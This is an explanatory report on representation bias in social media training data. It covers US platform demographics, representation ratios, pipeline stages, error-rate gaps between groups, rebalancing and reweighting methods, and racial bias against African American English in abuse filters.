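# Representation bias in social media data and unfair outcomes in the systems trained on it

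## From platform users to training data: the stages, the terms and the current figures

Representation bias is a mismatch between the make-up of a dataset and that of the population the resulting system will be used on. Social media data often raise this problem because developers use posts, photos and comments to build many automated systems, such as abuse filters, depression screening tools, models that estimate where a disease is spreading, and language models. People who post differ from the public in age, sex, education, race, language and location. A system trained mostly on some groups may serve others badly, though how often and how badly varies a good deal between kinds of system.

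A well-known example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images used to train many image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category). Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, report that about 45% of the images come from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 2.1% come from India and 1% from China, although each country has more than a sixth of the world's people. In 2017 tests by Shankar and colleagues, a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India than on Western ones in several categories, including "bridegroom".

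Counts show that Indian photographs are scarce in ImageNet, and tests show that the classifier makes more mistakes on them, but it takes further evidence to show that the scarcity causes the mistakes. Perhaps the people who labelled ImageNet had a Western wedding in mind. Suresh and Guttag illustrate why the cause matters with two invented engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that learns from human ratings of job candidates and seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. He also collects many more women's records, but the model's behaviour does not change, because the new records carry the same skewed ratings.

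Their own definition of representation bias includes the failure, so a group counts as under-represented only when the model also generalises poorly to it. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to find and repair the problem, adopts the same wording. It seems better to reserve the term for the mismatch, so that whether the mismatch caused the failure remains a separate question.

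### From the public to the people who post

A post goes through several stages before it affects a decision. Some of the population have accounts on a platform, and some of those account holders post. A company or research team collects some of the posts and discards part of the collection. Annotators label the rest, a model is trained on the labeled posts, and someone uses the model's output to make a decision. The mix of people represented can shift at every stage, and a later shift can enlarge an earlier one or partly undo it.

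The starting point is the target population, the people on whom the system will be used. If that is everyone, the first people lost are those who don't use the internet, and so can't be on any platform. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), estimates that 74% of the world's population, about 6 billion people, was online in 2025. Those offline are concentrated in poor countries. According to the World Bank, less than a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, while use is nearly universal in many high-income countries.

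The best current figures for the United States come from *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for any one group.

| % of US adults who ever use | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 84 | 70 | 51 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
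| Ages 18–29 | 95 | 69 | 79 | 65 | 40 | 31 |
| Ages 30–49 | 91 | 78 | 64 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Ages 50–64 | 85 | 71 | 41 | 31 | 18 | 17 |
| Ages 65+ | 65 | 59 | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 85 | 63 | 45 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| Women | 83 | 77 | 56 | 43 | 23 | 14 |
| White | 83 | 71 | 46 | 30 | 25 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 85 | 70 | 60 | 53 | 19 | 20 |
| Black | 84 | 68 | 55 | 51 | 26 | 25 |
| Asian | 95 | 70 | 69 | 37 | 43 | 27 |
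| High school or less | 77 | 67 | 42 | 43 | 12 | 14 |
| Some college | 87 | 74 | 52 | 42 | 27 | 20 |
| College graduate | 90 | 70 | 59 | 28 | 36 | 22 |

Age makes the largest difference on most platforms. Graduates are three times as likely as people with a high-school education or less to use Reddit, but considerably less likely to use TikTok. Among rural adults, 16% use Reddit, compared with 29% of suburban adults, while Facebook is more popular in rural areas than in cities. Because the skew differs by platform, a developer who switches platforms changes which groups are underrepresented. "Ever use" is also a looser measure than holding an account, since anyone can watch YouTube without one.

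The representation ratio puts these gaps on a common scale. It is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the target population, so that 1 is a proportionate match and anything below 1 is under-representation. Take people aged 65 and over on X, with all US adults as the target population, and treat the list of X users as the dataset. Let *a* be the share of adults who are 65 or over. Since 7% of them use X and 18% of all adults do, they make up 0.07*a* / 0.18 of X's users. Dividing by *a* gives

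ratio = (0.07*a* / 0.18) / *a* = 7 / 18 ≈ 0.39.

The size of the group cancels out, so the two percentages in the table are enough to calculate the ratio. X has about two fifths as many older users as it would if its users matched the population. Pew rounds to whole percentages, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.43 even before sampling error. The same calculation gives 1.72 for adults under 30, 0.78 for women on X, and 0.48 for people with a high-school education or less on Reddit. Black adults are over-represented on both X (1.39) and TikTok (1.38), so if a filter treats their posts worse, a shortage of Black users cannot be the reason, although a shortage that arises at a later stage might be.

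The totals in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) are within one point of the 2026 totals for every platform in the table except X, where use fell from 21% to 18%. The party balance on X changed too. In 2023 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use it (26% against 20%), in 2025 Republicans were more likely to (24% against 19%), and in 2026 the difference was within sampling error. The surveys also have limitations. Pew conducted its 2025 survey only in English and Spanish, the response rate was 29%, and its figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers.

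People can use a platform without supplying much data. In a separate 2025 survey that Gottfried and Park report, 10% of adults visited X every day (15% of men and 6% of women). The ratio for women was therefore 0.6 among daily visitors, compared with 0.78 among all users a year later. The ratio for people over 65 was nearly the same on both measures.

Posting is concentrated among far fewer users than visiting is. Pew Research Center followed 917 public Twitter accounts of US adults for three months in 2021 and found that the most active quarter wrote 97% of the tweets (*The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*). That quarter posted a median of 65 tweets a month, while the median for everyone else was zero. A random sample of 10,000 tweets from those accounts would include about 300 from the less active three quarters. Pew found a similar pattern on TikTok in 2023, when the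 top quarter of users had posted 98% of the public videos and about half of all users had never posted one (*How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*).

These counts are a few years old, but the pattern appears durable. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) divided eight datasets from X, YouTube and Gab (a lightly moderated network) into five-day windows and measured how unequally posts and reactions were spread among users. Inequality stayed broadly stable within each platform, though over such short windows posts were spread somewhat more evenly than likes and replies. Their X data end in February 2023, so they are only indirect evidence about X today. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) traces the inequality in news sites' comment sections mainly to a few people who comment a great deal, with most other commenters close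 to an equal share.

Concentration alone need not change the demographic mix. If the most prolific quarter of users were a random sample of all users, the data would come from fewer people but keep the same proportions. Something similar seems to hold on TikTok, at least for who has ever posted, since Pew found no significant difference by sex, party or education. On Twitter, however, 44% of heavy users were under 30, compared with 20% of other users.

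The people who post about politics on X can differ in partisanship from its users as a whole. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, took two waves of a national election survey and weighted each X user by how often that person reported posting about politics. In 2020 Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in posts. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points, while users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. The size of the swing depends on self-reports and on a rough conversion of answers such as "multiple times per day" into numbers of posts, but a change this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the conversion. A model trained on political posts from 2020 and used on X in 2024 would have processed posts from a rather different mix of people.

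The mix of participants also depends on the subject. *Quantifying participation biases on social media* (Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi, 2023) defines participation bias as the difference between who joins a discussion and who is on the platform, and estimates it for gun control on Twitter. In a poll used in the study, 86% of Democratic men, 92% of Democratic women, 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women thought it more important to control gun violence than to protect gun rights. If the four groups tweeted about guns in equal numbers, 56% of the participants should favour control. A lower figure on Twitter suggests more Republicans in the discussion, and a higher one more Democrats. One poll question is not enough to estimate the four groups' shares, so the method combines several questions with prior knowledge of the platform's users. The study estimated that slightly more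 Republicans than Democrats, and more men than women, took part, at a time when Twitter's users leaned Democratic and were evenly split by sex.

This approach avoids guessing a person's sex or politics from a name or photo. Its weakness is the assumption that people express the same opinions on Twitter as they would to a pollster. If the Democrats who tweet about guns like them more than most Democrats do, that difference in opinion will appear in the model's results as a difference in who took part. The reversal on gun control is therefore a model's estimate, and a fairly small one. The general point that different topics attract different people does not depend on that reversal.

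### From posts to decisions

Topic matters so much because many teams gather data by keyword sampling, which means searching for chosen words instead of drawing posts at random. Each list of words selects a topic, with whatever participation bias that topic has, and misses people who discuss it in other words or another language. Private accounts are also missing from the data. Only about one in nine adult Twitter users had a private account in 2021, but on TikTok 52% of users had posted a video and only 40% had posted one that the public could see.

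The Gab data of Pecile and colleagues show how much a sample can narrow at this stage. The collection began in June 2020 from the platform's general stream. When Gab closed access to the stream, collection continued from the timelines of 930,000 users already on file, which excluded anyone who joined later. Keeping only posts with the words "Trump" or "Biden" then left 468,000 posts by about 14,000 people. This filter was sensible for studying political talk, but a developer who later used the file as a sample of Gab would have only about 1.5% of the listed users, selected by their interest in an election. Shahbazi and colleagues call such material "found data" and think it is most likely a biased sample, since the people who use such data usually had no control over how it was collected.

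Teams then filter the posts, deleting duplicates, reposts, very short posts and text in the wrong language, generally for good reasons. Because people use social media differently, these filters remove more of some people's posts than others'. Among the most active quarter of Twitter users, only 14% of posts were original tweets, about half were retweets and a third were replies. A rule that keeps only original tweets therefore discards most of these users' posts, and it excludes anyone who only replies or retweets. A language filter can similarly exclude posts by people who mix two languages or write in a dialect the filter does not recognise.

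People drop out of the data less often at the labelling stage, though teams that discard posts on which annotators disagree may lose the speech annotators know least well. The greater risk is that the labels will be wrong more often for one group than another.

Training then reduces the model's average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Testing can miss the resulting errors if the test data underrepresent the same group, a problem Suresh and Guttag call evaluation bias. For example, if the group supplies 5% of the test posts and the system errs on 20% of them, against 10% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is only 10.5%.

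In the last stage, the platform turns a score into an action. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Baumann, 2025), describes the usual process. The system computes a predictive score from data about a person or post, and the platform removes the post if the score is above a threshold. A uniform threshold can still produce unequal results if the scores are too high for one group. The outcome also depends on moderators, who may follow the score blindly or overrule it.

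### Four kinds of data bias

Representation bias is only one of the faults people mean when they call data biased. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources of harm, and a later version of their framework, described in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), has seven. Most of them concern modelling and use. Four kinds of data bias are relevant to social media posts.

Historical bias is present when data accurately reflect an unequal world. In 2018, women made up 5% of chief executives at the 500 largest US companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure. Whether it should have is a question of values, which better sampling cannot answer.

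Measurement bias arises when a recorded quantity is used in place of the one that matters, and the relationship between the two differs across groups. The standard example is using arrests to measure crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same amount of crime there produces more arrests, and a model trained on arrests will overestimate the risk there.

Label bias is measurement bias in the answers a model learns from, such as when annotators mark harmless posts in one dialect as offensive. Suresh and Guttag do not name it separately, but it comes up often enough in work on social media to need its own name.

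A single abuse filter could have all four biases. Its data might contain few posts by older people (representation bias). Its annotators might misread a dialect (label bias). Its developers might count complaints from other users as a sign of abuse, although some groups attract more complaints for the same behaviour (measurement bias). And a minority's name might appear mostly in attacks on that minority, so that even accurate data teaches the filter to treat the name as a sign of abuse (historical bias).

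The remedies differ, as notation from Suresh and Guttag shows. A sampling function *s* picks *n* people from a population of *N*. The function *r* then turns their real characteristics into features, and *t* turns their real outcomes into labels. Collecting more data from a neglected group changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, so it repairs representation bias but doesn't correct the labels on a mislabelled dialect. The engineer with the job ratings tried to repair *s* even though the fault was in *t*.

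### What "representative" can mean

A dataset with no representation bias could be called representative, but "representative" has several meanings. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) find uses ranging from "typical", to a proportionate match between sample and population, to coverage or inclusiveness. They also explain why the more ambitious hope of matching a population on every variable at once is impossible. No one can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for all combinations of variables. A sample with the right proportions by age and by sex can still have too few older women.

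In machine learning, the meanings of "representative" that conflict most are the ones Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call the miniature and coverage. A miniature keeps each group's share of the population, while coverage requires only that every relevant group be present, in any proportion. If a group makes up 2% of the public, a miniature of 1,000 people includes 20 of its members, probably too few to learn much from. Raising the number to 200 improves coverage, but the sample is no longer a miniature. An opinion estimate needs the right proportions, or weights that restore them, whereas a classifier that has to work for everyone may do better with the 200. A representation ratio of 1 therefore guarantees less than it seems to. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of pregnant people, who might be 5% of the adults in a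 medical dataset, so that even perfect random sampling would leave few of them to learn from.

Survey statisticians long ago avoided part of the difficulty by applying the word "representative" to the sampling method. Chasalow and Levy recount that Jerzy Neyman argued for representative methods of sampling in 1934. In the probability sampling that grew out of such work, everyone has a known chance of selection, which statisticians use to calculate weights. These chances are unknown for scraped posts, because nobody can say how likely a given 70-year-old in Ohio was to open an account, write about the flu and use the word that the researcher searched for. Weighting by age or sex corrects only for those characteristics, and researchers have to assume that the people in each group who posted are otherwise similar to those who didn't.

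Representation bias depends on the target population, which changes with the use, so it cannot be judged from the data alone. A perfectly random sample of posts on X would be representative for a filter that will only ever moderate X, and its scarcity of older people would not be a fault. If the same sample were used to estimate how many Americans have the flu, its representation ratio for people over 65 would be at most about 0.4, and lower if they post less than other users.

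### False positives, false negatives and equalised odds

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system works worse for a group, because it combines two kinds of error that harm different people. Wrongly flagging a harmless post silences its author, and missing a hateful post leaves its target exposed. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, such as harmless posts, that the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives, such as hateful posts, that it misses.

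Suppose that a filter reads 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Correctly left alone | 950 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |

Harmless posts by people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged. The difference sounds smaller when stated as five percentage points.

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion that requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. In Shahbazi and colleagues' notation, *h*(*x*) = 1 means that the system flags post *x*, *y* = 1 means that the post really is hateful, and *g* is the author's group. Equalised odds holds when Pr(*h*(*x*) = 1 | *y* = 0, *g*) and Pr(*h*(*x*) = 1 | *y* = 1, *g*) are each the same for every *g*. The filter in the table does not meet this criterion because its false positive rates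 differ between the two groups. Calculating its false negative rates would require a separate count of hateful posts, but the filter would not meet the criterion even if it missed exactly 20% of them in both groups.

The number of test posts also matters. With 1,000 per group, the five-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 per group and the same error rates (5 wrongly flagged posts against 10), the margin is about 7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A real disadvantage can therefore go undetected when a group has few posts in the test data.

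Label bias can also hide a gap between groups, because both error rates are measured against the labels, even where the labels are wrong. If annotators make the same mistake as the filter on 60 of the 100 wrongly flagged posts from group B and mark them as hateful, those 60 count as correct detections. That leaves 940 posts in group B labelled "harmless", of which the filter flagged 40, so the measured false positive rate is 4.3%. By this measure group B does slightly better than group A, although the filter still flags twice as many harmless posts from group B.

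## Why a group's small share can raise its error rate

Training usually adjusts a model until its average error on the training data is as low as possible. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size:

total error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the training data × group's error rate)

If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, the total is 0.9 times A's error rate plus 0.1 times B's. A model that makes one fewer mistake per hundred in A and eight more per hundred in B has a lower total, so training selects it. (In practice training minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, called a loss, but the group weights are the same.)

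*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) expresses the error for a whole population in the same way, weighting each group by its share of the population. People aged 65 and over have a representation ratio of 0.39 on X, so they have about two fifths of the weight they would have in a proportionate sample.

A low weight doesn't produce a high error rate by itself. If one model can be right about everybody, the total is lowest when every group's error is zero, whatever the shares. A gap needs some further cause. Perhaps one rule cannot fit both groups, or the small group has too few examples, or the features (the information the model receives) predict the outcome less well in that group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups into matching parts:

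gap = | difference in bias + difference in variance + difference in noise |

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, the error that would remain after averaging a model's predictions over many training samples. The three differences can have opposite signs, so two large ones may cancel and leave only a small gap.

### One rule for two groups

Suppose an abuse filter gives each post a score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. In group A, the posts scoring above 0.5 are abusive. In group B, the true cut-off is 0.3, perhaps because its members insult each other in milder words. The filter must use the same cut-off, *c*, for both groups.

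For any *c* between 0.3 and 0.5, the filter wrongly flags A's posts that score between *c* and 0.5, and misses B's abusive posts that score between 0.3 and *c*. If B's share of the data is *b*, then

total error = (1 − *b*)(0.5 − *c*) + *b*(*c* − 0.3).

Raising *c* by 0.01 takes one percentage point off A's error and adds one to B's, so the larger group gets its own cut-off.

| B's share of the data | Best cut-off | A's error | B's error | Total error |
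|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0–20% | 20–0% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 2% |

Raising B's share from 10% to 40% does not lower B's error rate. At equal shares, every cut-off in the range gives the same total error, and once B is the larger group, all the error falls on A. Real scores are rarely spread so evenly, so the best cut-off usually moves more gradually, but rebalancing (changing group shares by adding, dropping or repeating examples) still only moves error from one group to the other.

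A cut-off of 0.4 would give both groups an error rate of 10%. The filter would still not meet equalised odds, because A's errors would all be false positives (20% of its harmless posts) and B's would all be false negatives (14% of its abusive posts). If B really is 10% of the users, this cut-off would also raise the overall error rate from 2% to 10%.

The conflict disappears if the model can tell the groups apart, because it can then apply 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both error rates then fall to zero whatever each group's share of the data, as long as there are enough of B's posts for the model to learn the 0.3 value.

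### Too few examples

The number of posts needed depends on the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of posts. In a dataset with 900 posts from group A and 100 from group B, an estimate for B has three times the standard error of the same estimate for A, if the two groups vary equally. A cut-off set too high or too low causes mistakes, so the extra noise raises B's expected error.

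More data in the same proportions reduces this kind of gap, but it would change nothing in the cut-off example. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on the Adult dataset, 32,561 census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. Extrapolating from the curve, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates, so sampling noise explained only part of the difference.

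Rolf and colleagues describe a group's error with a formula that separates its own data from everyone else's:

error ≈ *S* / *m*^*p* + *T* / *n*^*q* + *D*

Here *m* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups. *S* and *T* measure how much the group's error depends on *m* and *n*, respectively. The exponents *p* and *q* set how fast the error falls as those numbers grow, and *D* is the error that no amount of data removes.

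A developer who cares only about overall accuracy may have reason to over-represent a minority in the training data. If a group is 10% of the population, *p* is 1, and *S* is the same for both groups, the formula implies that the average error over the whole population is lowest when that group makes up 25% of the training data. Raising its share from 10% to 25% cuts the *S* term by 60% for the small group and raises it by 20% for the large one, so the population average of that term falls by a fifth. An equal split gives the same average as the original 90 to 10 split.

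It is harder to say how much to over-represent the group. The exponents *p* that Rolf and colleagues fitted to real data ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between groups. If *p* were 0.5 for both groups, the best share in this example would be about 19%. They also tried using a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres that would minimise the higher of the two genres' errors in a later set of 40,000. Across ten such pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

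### Features that predict less well in one group

Some gaps in error rate do not depend on the groups' shares of the data. Suppose B's members more often comment on a picture that the filter doesn't receive, so the best possible filter gets 95% of A's posts right from the text but only 88% of B's. Training on B's posts alone would still leave B's error at 12%. Chen and colleagues prove that if this minimum error, called irreducible noise, differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by getting new information or by performing worse than the best possible model.

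Their income data may be an example. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help.

A small group does not always have the highest error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%.

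Scarce data does seem to have caused the errors in the well-known case of the Framingham Heart Study, which Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*. The study's original participants were nearly all white, and its formula for heart disease risk was inaccurate for other populations. When researchers re-estimated the formula from racially diverse data, using the same risk factors, it worked about equally well across racial groups, so the risk factors themselves had been informative enough.

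### An exactly solvable model

These causes interact, which makes them hard to separate in real data. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) introduces an artificial problem in which researchers can vary one cause at a time. Each person is represented by a long list of numbers, called features. The two groups form overlapping clouds of points, and each group has its own linear rule for the correct answer. A single linear classifier is trained on both groups together. Methods from statistical physics give its accuracy on each group when the numbers of people and features are both very large. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it.

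The classifier does badly on the small group when that group's rule differs from the majority's, as in the cut-off example. It can also do badly on the small group even when both groups follow exactly the same rule and the classifier can learn it, if group membership is correlated with the answer. This effect is stronger when data are scarce.

In the model, equal shares of the data close the gap in error rates if the two groups are otherwise alike. If one group's data vary more, a gap remains even when each group supplies half the data. A group with only 10% of the data can have the higher accuracy if its members are similar enough to each other. The representation ratio does not measure how much the data vary within each group.

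In the model, training a separate classifier for each group to handle conflicting rules tends to hurt the small group, whose classifier can no longer learn from the majority's data. When the rules are similar, even the larger group can benefit from joint training. Chen and colleagues saw something comparable in preliminary tests, where separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose a compromise in which each group has its own classifier, but a penalty pulls the two classifiers towards each other. This gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness in the model and in early tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model's two round clouds and linear rule are far simpler than language, so it is better evidence that these effects can occur than of how often they occur.

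### When more representative data made matters worse

Borza and colleagues looked for such effects in six tables of real records:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,454 | Passing the bar exam |
| Lending Club | 124,040 | Repaying a loan |
| Intensive Care | 48,612 | Recovery |
| Texas Salary | 142,981 | Earning $75,000 or more |
| Adult Income | 46,447 | Earning $50,000 or more |
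| Community Crime | 1,994 | Low crime risk |

For the first four, they drew training sets of 2,000 records, varying one group's share across 200 values from 0% to 100%. They then compared the groups on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They conclude that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers, and that oversampling a scarce group sometimes made the model worse for that group.

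The conclusion depends heavily on the method of adding records. One method sampled people at random within each group from the whole dataset. In the intensive care data, raising a group's share this way helped that group or did it no harm, but the gains were often small. At least one mix of the two age groups gave them equal results, but for ethnicity and gender, one group did better at every share.

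The other method imitated a study that recruits through hospitals, by choosing the hospitals that would bring the sample closest to a target share. Raising one ethnic or gender group beyond its share of the test data then reduced accuracy for everyone, including that group. Two algorithms for choosing hospitals gave similar results, so the drop seems to come from recruiting by hospital. This is probably because reaching a high share means relying on a few hospitals where the group is common and whose patients are unusual in other ways.

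None of the six datasets contains social media posts, and a model trained on 2,000 rows of a table may behave differently from one trained on millions of posts. The problem with sites probably still applies to social media. If a team adds posts by older people from a few Facebook groups for retired teachers, its representation ratio will improve, but its model will learn mainly how retired teachers write.

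In the Adult Income data, Borza and colleagues found that the shares of men and women hardly mattered except near 0% and 100%. A more complex model, with more and deeper decision trees, did narrow the gap between men and women, and it tended to raise overall accuracy too. This suggests that the simpler models applied one crude rule to both groups. Extra complexity usually helped in the other datasets they tried, though in a couple of cases it made little difference.

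### Which groups gain from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked whether anyone can predict which groups will benefit. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, coloured handwritten digits, and Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they fine-tuned a model eleven times, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the size of the training set fixed.

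In the three real datasets, the fitted gain in a group's accuracy over that whole range varied from zero to about 14 percentage points. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not their images were in the fine-tuning data. Groups that had been scarce, that the model had performed poorly on, or that had imbalanced labels did not reliably benefit, though all three are commonly expected to.

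The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. For example, a model that sorts coloured digits into odd and even does not need colour, so one trained only on green digits also works on red ones. But the model relies on the digit's shape, so its accuracy on digits over five fell sharply as their share of the data fell. By the same reasoning, a filter should need many posts in a dialect only if it represents that dialect differently from the rest.

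In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of image raised average group accuracy by two or three points. Alloula and colleagues warn against using such results to justify neglecting marginalised groups. Their categories, such as white and non-white, were coarse and could hide differences within each group. They also changed the groups' shares while keeping the total amount of data fixed, which differs from collecting more data.

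Unequal shares can work as well as equal ones. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes of four groups in each of four datasets, one of them drawn from Civil Comments. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one, and some beat it. Rolf and colleagues similarly found that, in a set of animal and vehicle pictures, overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than about 10% or more than 80% of the training data. These experiments suggest that near-absence is a greater danger than moderate under-representation, at least for groups that the model cannot learn about from other people's data.

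### Rebalancing, reweighting and worst-group training

Collecting more data is expensive, so many teams change the mix of the data they already have. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) notes that repeating a small group's examples has the same expected objective as giving each one extra weight. Both methods make the group's errors count for more in the total error, which can shift a rule that favours the majority. But neither adds information, so they don't make up for having too few examples. Dropping some of the majority's examples also changes the weights, but it discards data.

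The choice between repeating examples and dropping them can greatly affect accuracy on the worst group. Pan and colleagues used Waterbirds, a standard test in which a model must separate water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against a matching background, which can mislead the model. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. In one unbalanced version, accuracy on the worst group was 37.6%. Repeating examples until the groups were equal left it at 36.6%, while dropping examples raised it to 83.7%. Repetition may have failed because a large network can memorise a few repeated pictures. But *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a single run on Waterbirds in which extra sampling of likely minority examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the majority groups by only one or two points.

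Results for demographic groups are more encouraging in some fields. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) finds that rebalancing often narrows gaps by gender, age and accent in speech and speaker recognition. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique that creates synthetic minority examples, describes the technique's effect on fairness as unsettled. It found fairness comparisons only in health care, and all but one reported smaller disparities.

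Standard reweighting multiplies each person's contribution by their group's population share divided by its training share (the inverse of the representation ratio), so each X user aged 65 or over would count about 2.6 times. This corrects the average, but large weights can let a few people dominate the result. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group was nearly absent, had little effect on two datasets, and increased the error on book reviews.

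Reweighting can also make two groups more equal by harming one of them. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) describes 3,000 simulated datasets in which 7–14% of people had the outcome to be detected. When the outcome was more common in the minority, reweighting raised the minority's false negative rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase produced roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in equality, so the harm would look like an improvement if only the gap between the groups were reported.

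Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the weighted sum with a maximum. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the usual form:

choose the model that minimises the largest group error

In the cut-off example, minimizing the maximum group error selects 0.4 whatever the groups' shares, with 10% error in each group. Rolf and colleagues found that this method reduced group errors more than reweighting did in two image datasets, and at some extreme shares it also lowered the population's overall error. It is less suitable when one group's features are uninformative. If group B's error cannot fall below 12%, group A's can rise from 5% to 12% without changing the maximum, so the criterion does not prevent this increase.

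*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the method to language models, but its groups are levels of difficulty, not kinds of people. Worst-group training is harder to apply to demographic groups on social media because it normally requires a group label for every example, and users seldom state their race or age. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines a partial workaround that balances the classes (abusive and harmless posts, for instance) and retrains only the model's final layer. On CelebA, this matched the best worst-group accuracy that class balancing achieved with full training. However, it works by changing group shares indirectly, so it would not change the share of a group that is equally scarce among abusive and harmless posts.

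## Abuse filters and African American English

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, and abuse filters often misclassify it as hostile. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service developed by a Google subsidiary. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

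At least one of the datasets behind the best-known results over-represented AAE but lacked harmless posts in AAE, so a shortage of AAE overall does not explain the bias in that case.

### How teams built the Twitter datasets

By one estimate, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so a random sample gives a model few examples of abuse to learn from. Most teams have instead sampled tweets that contain certain keywords. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examines five datasets, named here after their creators.

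| Dataset | Choice of tweets | Annotators | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy (2016) | 17 terms that the researchers considered hateful | The researchers, with an outside review | 16,849 |
| Waseem (2016) | Drawn from the same collection | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 6,909 |
| Davidson (2017) | Terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech terms | US crowdworkers | 24,783 |
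| Golbeck (2017) | Ten keywords and phrases | The researchers | 20,360 |
| Founta (2018) | A random sample, plus negative tweets with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | 91,951 |

Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, labelled the Founta dataset. Nearly half of them were in Venezuela, and the dataset's creators did not consider whether this affected the labels.

A keyword list can skew a dataset towards one dialect when speakers of that dialect use the most common keywords more than other people do. The Davidson dataset started from a long list of terms, but a few that are frequent in AAE appeared so often on Twitter that AAE ended up over-represented.

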